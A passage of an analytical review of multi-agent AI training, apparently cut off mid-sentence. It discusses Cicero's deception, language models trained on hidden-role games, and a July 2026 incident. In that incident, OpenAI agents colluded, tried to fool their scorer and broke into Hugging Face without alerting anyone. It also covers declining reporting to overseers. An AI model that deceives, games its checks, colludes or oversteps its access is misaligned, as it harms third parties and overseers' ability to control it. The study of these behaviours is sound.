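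The designers' defence is that each message matched what Cicero planned at that moment, and that the plan sometimes changed later. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of them, Mike Lewis, to this effect. Cicero's design makes this at least possible, because it recalculated its plan after every message.

*AI Deception* rejects this defence for the North Sea case, because Cicero had already planned the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England. Someone who agrees to share a flat has lied if they had already signed a lease elsewhere, but has only changed their mind if they later get a job in another city. The LessWrong post grants that Cicero's plan could have changed between one message and the next, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception and argues that the effect on the other player matters more than what happened inside the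 program.

Much of the disagreement comes from how little the honesty rule covered. It required a message to match Cicero's current plan, but didn't require Cicero to keep to that plan or warn an ally when it changed. The last filter also removed messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's intended move, as an honest warning to England about an attack usually would. Cicero could therefore stay silent about an attack without lying. Because the rule covered only moves, it didn't prevent the language model from copying a human excuse about a girlfriend.

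Some of Cicero's false messages were probably mistakes. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged that about 7% of its language model's unfiltered messages didn't fit its plan. In another test, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the messages it should have caught and removed 24% of all messages. If these rates held in real games, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent (0.07 × 0.35 / 0.76) would have contradicted its plan, or around four of the roughly 132 messages it sent per game.

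*AI Deception* defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and the North Sea case fits it well. But a list of striking cases can't show how often Cicero deceived people, or whether it did so more often than human players, who also break promises.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a way to count such cases. The method compares the orders a player planned before negotiating, the moves described in its messages and its final orders. A player who planned to attack from the start but promised peace was probably lying. A player who first planned for peace but attacked after hearing from a third player may have changed plans.

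Agents can learn to mislead even without messages copied from people. *AI Deception* also describes an earlier negotiation program from Meta that pretended to want items it didn't value, so that it could later give them up as a concession. Its developers reported that it learned this simply by trying to achieve its goals. The trick works because neither side knows what the other values. It would be pointless in a team with a shared reward, where an agent gains from telling its partners the truth.

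### Training language models on hidden-role games

Cicero needed a planner because its language model couldn't plan well. Recent projects instead teach a language model strategy directly through reinforcement learning, often with hidden-role games. In Werewolf, for example, a few players are secretly werewolves and remove one villager each night. During the day, everyone talks and votes to remove a suspect. The werewolves have to lie or at least avoid the truth, and the villagers have to detect when they do.

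In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three such games and tested it on three others. They first trained it to imitate turns from 292 games won by stronger models. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model controlled one player, frozen copies of it from the imitation stage controlled its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, controlled the other side. The reward depended on whether the model's side won, with a penalty for moves that the game software couldn't read. Each update used 36 starting positions, with eight games played from each.

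| Training | Wins in the three trained games | Wins in three new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Written strategy guide, no training | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation, then 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The gain in the trained games is reliable. A second full run reached 81.4%, and ten shorter runs averaged 75.0%. The gain in new games is less certain, because He and colleagues chose the checkpoint at 180 updates partly for its good results in those games. At the same point, the second full run won 38.1% of the new games, slightly less than after imitation. The ten shorter runs, whose checkpoints were not chosen this way, averaged 45.8%. The gain over imitation in new games is therefore probably closer to 6 points than to the 15 in the table.

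The model became better at finding hidden players, but its improvement at hiding didn't transfer to a new opponent. These are its win rates over all six games:

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden players, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding hidden players, against an unfamiliar model | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
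| Hiding, against an unfamiliar model | 37.5% | 37.5% |

He and colleagues suggest that the model's deception adapted to its training opponent. A lie has to convince the listener, and the lies that work may differ between models. Detecting a liar relies more on evidence in the game, such as contradictory claims, which is available against any opponent.

The majority side improved partly because its players got better at detecting hidden players and partly because they learned to vote together. The share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% to 82% in the trained games and from 47% to 64% in the new ones. Speeches calling for a vote against a named player rose from 8% to 32% of the total, and in Werewolf the villagers' vote was unanimous in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. At least in the new games, the whole team in the tests consisted of copies of the trained model, and an unfamiliar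 teammate might not follow these voting habits.

The way the model lied also changed. After imitation, hidden players stated something they knew to be false in 13% of speeches, and this fell to 8% after 180 updates. Over the same period, the share of speeches in which they cast suspicion on a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. A remark such as "I have a bad feeling about her" is less risky than a false statement of fact because other players can't check it against the record.

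This preference for evasion also appeared outside the games, in AI-LieDar, a test that gives an assistant a reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to. The share of conversations with an outright falsehood fell from 47% after imitation to 31% after 240 updates, while the share with concealment or evasion rose from 27% to 45%. The combined share barely changed (74% and 76%), so the model was no more likely to be truthful, although a monitor that checks only for false statements would record an improvement.

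Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled the speeches behind these behaviour figures, though He and colleagues kept a label only when the words it quoted appeared in the speech. No people played in the experiment, so it doesn't show how well the model would deceive people or detect their deception.

Longer training made the model worse at the new games. Between 180 and 240 updates, its win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the games it trained on but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in the new ones. In The Resistance, one of the new games, spies won 52 of 60 games after 180 updates and 27 after 240. Spies can win by sabotaging missions, but the trained spies had started to cooperate on many of them.

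He and colleagues also compared training one player with training both teams through self-play. Self-play did equally well at first, winning 68.6% of the trained games after 40 updates, but it collapsed near update 90, when the model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Training a whole team at once was more stable but reached only about 47% in the new games. Frozen teammates may have helped because they can't adapt to the learner, which makes it harder for the team to develop a private convention.

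Other studies report large gains with different rewards. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a method that rewards agents for reading other players accurately and influencing them as intended, but not for winning. During training, the win rate still rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon (the hidden-role game, not General Reasoning's model). The separate score for reading other players is clearer evidence of lie detection than the win rate, and it also improved, although less steadily.

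According to He and colleagues, the same study found that models don't reliably learn social deduction from rewards for winning and losing alone. He and colleagues' own model did learn from such rewards, possibly because it had already imitated winning games. A model that hasn't done so may win too rarely to learn much from the final result.

In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays every player in Werewolf, and the reward depends only on which side wins. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. This is evidence that the model became better at playing a werewolf, but it doesn't show whether the model also became better at identifying werewolves.

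Training on ordinary negotiation also transfers to some tasks more than others. Hua and colleagues (2026), cited by He and colleagues, trained a separate model for each of six kinds of negotiation and coordination, including haggling over a price and scheduling a meeting. Training on one kind helped most with others that had a similar structure. He and colleagues found something similar in a tournament of 17 games. Their models improved in hidden-role games and, at two of three model sizes, in bargaining, but not significantly in bluffing games.

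### Cooperation after training on a shared reward

Rewarding a model for winning a game of deception could be expected to make it deceptive. By the same reasoning, rewarding it for a team's success might make it more cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues tested this by putting copies of Avalon-M1-Mini into several games from economics and psychology that were not part of its training. They repeated each test at checkpoints from update 50 to update 200:

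| Behaviour | Update 50 | In between | Update 200 or shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents choosing stag in the stag hunt | 98% | steady fall after update 100 | 56% |
| Contributions to a public good | about 50% | 81% at update 100, 31% at update 150 | 50% to 53% |
| Contributions when agents can punish each other | 94% to 97% | 94% to 97% | 94% to 97% |
| Tokens spent against a rival team | 56% | about 2% at updates 150 to 165 | 10% to 12% |

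In the stag hunt game, eight agents play three rounds, choosing each time to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare guarantees 4 tokens. A stag is worth more, but the hunt succeeds only if at least six agents join it. Everyone does best if all choose the stag, but an agent that doubts that enough others will join is safer with the hare.

A modest loss of trust can make the hare the better choice. If each of the other seven agents independently chooses stag with the probability in the first column, the chance that at least five of them join is:

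| Chance that each other agent chooses stag | Chance of a successful hunt |
|---|---|
| 98% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 75% | 76% |
| 56% | 34% |

If a failed hunt pays nothing, a stag would have to be worth about 12 tokens to justify the risk in the last row. Agents also learn from failure. In one game at update 180, four agents chose stag in the first round and the hunt failed. Zarov and colleagues quote the reasoning of two agents who then decided that the hare was the safe choice for the next round. The number of successful hunts per game fell from 2.97 out of 3 to 1.47. If agents had chosen independently at the 56% rate, it would have been only 0.7, so some groups evidently kept cooperating while others gave up together.

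In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a pool that benefits the whole group. For example, four agents have 10 tokens each, and the game doubles the pool and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20. An agent that keeps its tokens while the other three contribute everything ends with 25, so it gains 5 by free-riding. If the others can fine it more than 5, free-riding no longer pays.

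Avalon-M1-Mini's agents started generously at every checkpoint, but from update 150 onwards their cooperation broke down as the game went on. Nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of these games, compared with 23% at update 100. A selfish player has the least reason to contribute in that round, because nobody can respond afterwards. The average contribution at update 200 was still about the same as at update 50, so the evidence shows a rise and a fall rather than a lasting decline.

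**Rival teams.** Agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, put them in a pool for all eight agents, or use them to harm the other team. At first they used more than half of them to harm the other team. That share fell sharply, but the pool for all eight never received more than 1%. The share that agents kept rose from 20% to about half, and most of the rest went to their own team.

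**Self-sacrifice.** In one game, a crew of eight is trapped underwater with enough air for only six to survive until rescue. Early in training, an average of 0.73 agents per game left beyond the two required. By update 200 this had fallen to 0.20. But in 2 of the 30 games at that checkpoint, the crew drew lots, most of the chosen agents refused to go, and everyone died. This had not happened at any earlier checkpoint. The average number of survivors fell to 5.10; without those two games it would have been about 5.5.

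Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. Agents cooperated when others could enforce it or when it benefited them within the game, and less when it depended on trust. The researchers argue that the agents didn't simply become more selfish, partly because they didn't mention self-interest more often in their stag hunt reasoning. The share of reasoning samples mentioning the safety of the guaranteed reward rose from 84% to at least 96%, while the share explicitly mentioning self-interest was 30% at update 50 and 18% to 25% near the end.

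The stag hunt is a poor test of selfishness, though. As *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains, players desert a stag hunt out of fear that others won't cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma they may also desert out of greed, because they gain by deserting a partner who cooperates. A selfish agent gains nothing by leaving a stag hunt when the others are cooperating, so we would expect no selfish reasoning there even from a selfish agent.

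Choosing the hare can also be correct. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes tests that place one agent among seven unfamiliar partners, where the right choice is to hunt whatever most of the partners hunt. An agent that always chooses stag would pass when they mostly hunt stags but fail when they mostly hunt hares. Avalon-M1-Mini, however, was playing with copies of itself that had been cooperating almost perfectly at update 50, so its own later caution made its partners unreliable.

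Several other results would also fit an agent that had become more selfish and so stopped paying to harm a rival, kept more tokens, contributed when it might face punishment and stopped contributing in the final round. Generous opening contributions and voluntary deaths fit this explanation less well. Conditional cooperation is a reasonable description of all these results, but the games don't clearly distinguish it from self-interest that responds to incentives.

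It is also unclear whether the shared reward caused the changes, because there was no matching model that trained alone. The first tests came at update 50, after a quarter of the training. Each agent's reasoning in the stag hunt also grew from about 700 words to 1,100 as training went on, and longer reasoning might lead an agent to notice more risks, whatever its reward.

### Randomised social preferences

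If training on a single shared reward doesn't produce reliable cooperation, one alternative is to vary how much agents' interests overlap. Bowen Baker of OpenAI tried this in 2020 by randomly changing, in each episode, how much each agent's reward depended on the others' rewards. Agents had only uncertain information about these ties, so they often had to infer from behaviour who was a friend.

The earlier example of two agents that can share findings shows why this might work. Suppose each agent's training reward also includes a fraction w of the other agent's points:

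| | Reward for sharing | Reward for staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Other agent shares | 2 + 2w | 3 − w |
| Other agent stays silent | −1 + 3w | 0 |

Sharing is the better choice in both rows when w is more than 1/3. If w varies between agents and episodes, some partners have a reason to share and others don't. In a repeated game, an agent then benefits from noticing which partners share and continuing to help only those who do.

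Baker found that agents trained this way learned to reciprocate, to consider how an agent had treated others, and to form teams. As a result, the group did better in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and more complex simulated worlds, where selfish agents normally fail to cooperate.

In Avalon's training, by contrast, teammates always have the same reward, which is like fixing w at 1. An agent never needs to find out whether a teammate is on its side, and it never practises rebuilding trust after a betrayal. This might explain why Avalon-M1-Mini's cooperation was fragile without enforcement, but nobody has tested that explanation on the model. Baker's agents also learned from scratch in fairly simple environments and didn't negotiate in human language.

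A direct test would be to train two copies of the same language model on the same tasks, one with a fixed shared reward and one with randomised preferences, and then place both among unfamiliar partners. Some of these partners should reciprocate and others should exploit generosity, because a model that cooperates with everyone would look trustworthy if all its partners were friendly.

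## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and the role of team training

Avalon's agents work together because they share a reward. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together even though each had its own task and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports released on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6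 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that Sol made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

### From an impossible test to an attack

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a target program using one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for several days.

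Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for each other. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 11 July, agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. They gained control of parts of the company's production infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Early the next day, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

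OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

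About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%.

### Leaders, owners and volunteers

Nobody appointed a leader in this incident, whereas Avalon's harness appoints a chief executive. The agent that started the main message board was asking for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent gave it its notes. The new agent then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed parts of their work on to others. It sent about 10% of all assignments made while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point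 received work that originated with it.

Different groups pursued different ways to cheat, and agents posted their findings and tools for everyone. They also developed rules about who owned a piece of shared work and who could veto a change. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown for objections, and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules sometimes failed. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, and agents occasionally overwrote each other's work.

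Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that could end their runs. One volunteer tried a risky action and never reported back as it had promised. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

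This generosity had limits. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it on itself, then cancelled minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own score too high. But Wijk and colleagues saw no agents free-riding on the general work of others.

They believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. For instance, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't study how the scorer (the program that grades it) handles that answer. With help from others, one agent arranged for the group to get some of this information after it had stopped. Still, the group had found no general way to cheat by 13 July, and it is unclear how much of the coordination was useful.

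### What the agents wanted

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

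The search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
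| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to understand the scorer for about 60% of them, and to find solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI emphasizes the theft of solutions more. Wijk and colleagues caution that the two reasons were often hard to separate, and they did not check the classifications in detail.

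Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. When one agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. So agents could respect an ethical limit even while using systems they had broken into.

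None of them alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents, less than 0.5%, considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Sometimes agents raised their concerns with the group instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### Explanations for the coordination

OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, which lets an agent start a few subagents and share work with them. Commentators soon connected this training with the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that training with subagents may have contributed to it. Understanding AI links the coordination to the multi-agent training that Brown described, and reports that he sounded proud and rueful that OpenAI's most advanced multi-agent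 abilities had first appeared in such an alarming way.

OpenAI accepts part of this explanation. It found that during training, agents had in rare cases learned to improvise ways of communicating when the official tool was switched off, and that training reinforced the habit. It believes the agents first generalised the habit from the official tool, because cooperation was useful there. This judgement deserves some weight, since OpenAI knows how it trained the model and has little incentive to blame its own methods. But the evidence comes from a review of past training runs, not an experiment.

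Another explanation is that the models' values were at fault. On this view, the agents wanted a passing score and cared too little about limits, and working in a group only made them more effective. OpenAI's report also gives this view some support, because it says communication between agents is "not inherently problematic" and describes a general rise in cheating during training.

These explanations can both be true, because one concerns why the agents cooperated and the other why they broke the rules. Accidental practice during training is a third possible cause. The three lead to different expectations:

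| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training with teammates | A similar model trained alone would seldom seek out and help other agents, even on harmless tasks | OpenAI's judgement that the habit spread from the official tool; no comparison model |
| Accidental practice at unauthorised communication | Agents properly isolated during training would do it less | Some reinforcement during training; a rise in serious cases but not in the overall rate |
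| Weak respect for limits | Agents would also break rules when alone, and a team with better values would cooperate without attacking anyone | Cheating by agents working alone; far fewer break-ins under stricter instructions |

The volunteers may be weaker evidence for team training than they seem, because an agent with a poor chance of success gives up very little by volunteering. They seem to be the strongest evidence because a shared reward teaches an agent to value its teammates' success, but such an agent would volunteer even if it valued that success only slightly. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it volunteers, it loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 3. It will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 0.02 / 3, or about 0.7%, of its own. If it had a 50% chance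 of passing, it would have to value another agent's pass at more than about 17% of its own.

Many volunteers were running out of budget or thought they had already spoiled their record by seeing the answer, so volunteering shows some concern for the group or willingness to obey it, but not necessarily much of either. Ordinary training to be helpful and follow instructions could also have produced this behavior. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might explain why agents treated requests from strangers as instructions.

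**Accidental practice.** In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other when they lacked files they needed. An agent that receives a file this way can earn a reward it would otherwise have missed, so training strengthens the habit of looking for messages and asking for help. The agent that supplies the file gains nothing unless it gets something in return. Accidental practice therefore explains why agents ask for help better than it explains why they give it. Agents could have learned to trade favours, but Wijk and colleagues found very few explicit trades in July and a great deal of free help. Team training or general helpfulness explains the free help better.

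OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication over one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. If this run had taught the agents to communicate without authorisation, the overall rate should have risen too. They may have learned to do it before this run, then used it for worse purposes as cheating became more common.

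Agents also broke rules without help. In one training task, an agent copied a hidden reference program instead of recreating it. Another took control of its test machine because the interface offered no proper way to change the date on a post. Both agents were rewarded. Impossible tasks then gave agents a strong reason to look for such shortcuts. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

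OpenAI later tested how often a model broke into infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. This suggests that training in teamwork isn't enough to cause an attack. But the results are preliminary, and the test didn't measure cooperation.

Working in a group may also weaken an agent's restraint, as the remark about "peers doing it" suggests. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that when one copy of a model misbehaves, others are likely to follow. More than 90% of the 533 established members of the message board soon joined the attack. That figure doesn't show how a typical agent would behave, because these agents had already chosen to join an unauthorised group. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for instance, only 6% took part in the conversation. The attackers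 also influenced each other, so their 700 decisions were not independent.

### The missing comparison

GPT-5.6 Sol can't stand in for a model that had no team training, because OpenAI says it trains its frontier models to use the collaboration tool. Its small share of the attackers is also hard to interpret without knowing how many copies of it OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, which suggests that the behaviour isn't specific to OpenAI's training. But those agents may have trained with teammates too.

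The independent investigators couldn't settle the question either. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training from their report to protect its intellectual property. They couldn't run the model themselves because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called in July for investigations, ideally by independent researchers, that trace agents' motives back to their training.

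A proper test would compare two matched models, one trained alone and one partly in teams, which the Avalon project also lacked. Neither model should be able to communicate by accident during training. Researchers would then place groups of copies of each model in sealed environments where they could discover messages from other agents, and give some groups solvable tasks and others impossible ones. If only the team-trained copies sought each other out and shared their work, including on solvable tasks, team training would be the likely cause of the coordination. If both models cheated equally often when alone, team training would not explain the cheating. The test would need many separate groups because agents in the same group copy each other.

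### Changes to OpenAI's training and monitoring

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. In August it published a plan to expand multi-agent training so that agents are harder to manipulate through channels they can't verify. It also plans to extend reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour to more of its reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during a training run.

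OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read agents' reasoning and actions in more of its training and testing, and wants to extend them to every model with access to tools. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the behaviours that will trigger a response. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. The stricter rule on pausing may matter just as much, because staff received the June alert and let the run continue.

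The change to multi-agent training may address only part of the problem. Teaching agents to distrust unverified messages should help against outsiders who pose as teammates. In July, however, most of the messages came from other OpenAI agents with similar goals, so an agent could have verified the sender and still joined the attack. Agents would also need to learn to refuse improper requests from teammates they have good reason to trust.

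## Refusing harm and reporting it after team training

An agent that refuses to join an attack leaves its teammates free to continue. Stopping them usually takes external reporting, which means telling a human overseer about the problem. None of the agents in the July attack did that. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1-Mini for both refusal and external reporting in three simulated scenarios based on the attack. They ran each scenario 30 times at ten points in training, from update 50 to update 200.

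### Three oversight scenarios

In the takeover scenario, eight agents can revoke a human committee's control. They can also petition the committee or file a concern with an independent inspector-general.

In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers face pressure to sign a doctored safety report on a product that could start fires. They can refuse, which costs them a bonus, and they can also tell the regulator.

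In the cyberattack scenario, some agents are confederates playing a role for the researchers. They urge the other agents to attack a simulated model hosting service to get credit for an evaluation task. The other agents can alert the team that runs the evaluation.

The model almost never did the harmful thing. No agent revoked the committee's control, although 88% to 98% of agents considered it at each checkpoint. At least 99% of engineers refused to sign, and no agent under test joined the attack. Reporting changed much more:

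| Who reported | Update 50 | In between | Update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover: runs with a concern or petition | 100% | at most 7% from update 100 | at most 7% |
| Whistleblowing: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36% to 38% at updates 165 to 170, 68% at update 190 | 53% |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at update 100, 0% to 3% from update 150 | 0% |

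The drops in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios are far too large to be due to chance. The whistleblowing result dipped and then recovered, and the difference between update 50 and update 200 is not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The refusals are also strong evidence, but 30 runs can miss a rare failure. A model with a 10% chance of seizing control in each run would have a 4% chance of never doing so in 30 runs. Given all 300 takeover runs, an average rate above 1% is unlikely.

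### Why refusal and reporting can come apart

Refusing to do harm takes one decision and no further action, but to report harm, an agent has to decide that the matter is its business, choose a recipient outside the team, write an account and send it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) quotes a definition of human whistleblowing as a deliberate, non-obligatory disclosure by an insider to an outside body that could put things right. An engineer who only refuses to sign does not meet that definition, because refusing discloses nothing to an outside body.

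Zarov and colleagues cite a similar distinction in research on people, where Near and Miceli (1985) separate recognising wrongdoing from reporting it. Avalon's agents mostly recognised the wrongdoing. For most of training, up to update 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of cyberattack runs, yet from update 150 almost no run contained a report.

The agents did raise objections, but with each other. At update 170, one agent posted in the team's general channel that several parts of the plan broke the rules and that it would not take part. The agents also had a formal tool for calling a stop, which they used once in all the cyberattack runs.

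When a single signature is enough to release the doctored report, refusal works only if every engineer refuses, but one engineer is enough to warn the regulator. If eight engineers each refuse 99% of the time, the chance that somebody signs is 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8%. Even at the lowest point, when about 37% of engineers reported, the chance that at least one of the eight would report is 1 − 0.63⁸ ≈ 98%.

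Agents that share a channel don't decide independently, so the true figures will differ. But the calculation shows that the whistleblowing scenario is less worrying than the other two. The regulator probably still heard from someone in many runs at the low point, while in the other scenarios usually nobody outside the team heard anything.

### Possible causes of the decline

Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "organisational insularity" and suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded it. But an action with no effect on the result has an average advantage of zero, so a missing reward alone doesn't make a behaviour rarer, and something else must have reduced reporting.

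The deadline is a possible but weak explanation, because a 250-token report takes five seconds on the clock used in Avalon's evaluations and episodes last for hours. It seems more likely that training replaced a habit of reporting problems to outsiders with one of reporting them to the team. Agents had tools for reporting problems to the chief executive and to colleagues, but not to anyone outside, and teams that caught their mistakes this way scored better. After thousands of such episodes, an agent might take any problem to the team by default.

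The whistleblowing results fit this explanation less well. The share of engineers who told the regulator rose from 38% or less at update 170 to 68% at update 190, although the developers had not started to reward reporting.

Another possibility is that each agent left the report to somebody else. Zarov and colleagues cite Darley and Latané's 1968 research on bystanders, who feel less responsible when others are present. Group size can't explain the change on its own, because the takeover teams at update 50 were just as large and every one of them reported. Training would have to have made agents rely on each other more, which is plausible because the teams were learning over the same period to give testing and review to particular specialists. An agent hired to write code may assume that contacting an inspector is someone else's job.

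Alternatively, reinforcement learning of any kind might have this effect. A model that trains alone on mathematics and programming also gets no reward for reporting anything to a regulator. Zarov and colleagues cite Agrawal and colleagues (2025), who found that single agents report wrongdoing less often when their task is more complex and when they have more alternatives to reporting. Reporting can therefore fall without any teammates, although that result concerns the test's setup, not the effects of training.

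A general loss of scruples is a poorer explanation, because a model that had stopped caring about harm should have refused less often, and this one didn't. Zarov and colleagues do mention research from 2025 in which models that learned to exploit flawed programming tasks became more broadly misaligned, even to the point of sabotage, and many of Avalon's training environments had such flaws.

The experiments can't decide between these explanations. As in the cooperation games, there was no matched model that trained alone, and without a test before update 50 nobody knows how often the model reported before reinforcement learning began. Comparing a team-trained model with a matched solo-trained one would help here too, as long as researchers tested each of them both alone and in groups:

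- If the team-trained model reported when alone but stayed silent in a group, it was probably leaving the job to others.
- If both models reported less after training, even when alone, teamwork would not be the cause.
- If reports recovered once some training tasks rewarded them, the missing reward would be the likely cause.

Another problem with the late cyberattack tests is that the confederates' model changed. Up to update 180, the confederates ran on the model from update 150. The researchers could no longer run that version for the last three tests, so they ran the confederates on the same checkpoint as the agents under test. This change can't explain the fall in reports, which was almost complete by update 150.

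The share of runs in which an agent considered alerting the evaluations team fell to 90% at updates 186 and 190 and to 70% at update 200. Only those three tests used different confederates. The share may have fallen because these confederates argued differently, or because the agents were losing the idea of reporting altogether.

### Ethical lapses in teams that never trained together

Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators found that, even without any team training, teams can behave worse than their members (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). They gave existing models different roles through prompts and set them to work on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, each based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal. In the other two, a team wrote software,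 either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans and had noticed that its best customers were poorer households that kept refinancing. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed financial health programmes instead. Its answer scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, offering them refinancing every 18 months, and keeping documents ready for regulators. This proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

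Across all 12 tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on the business goal and worse on ethics. Another language model graded the proposals, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing the source also rated the single agent higher on ethics, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals, which automatically score well on ethics, explain only about 22% of the ethics gap.

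Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main reasons. First, a manager divided the work into small jobs, and an agent with a narrow job, such as a financial projection, seldom thought about whom the whole plan would hurt. Second, when some agents raised concerns, others ignored their emails and left those agents out of later ones. If an agent refused to work on a proposal, its colleagues carried on without it.

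Avalon's near-universal refusal rates come from tests in which each agent could see the harmful act and had a clear chance to say no. A consultant who only looks up income by postcode has nothing obvious to refuse. Refusing visible harm may therefore not protect against harm that a team produces in pieces.

The size of the problem depends on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agentic work. These are the ethics scores of teams minus those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

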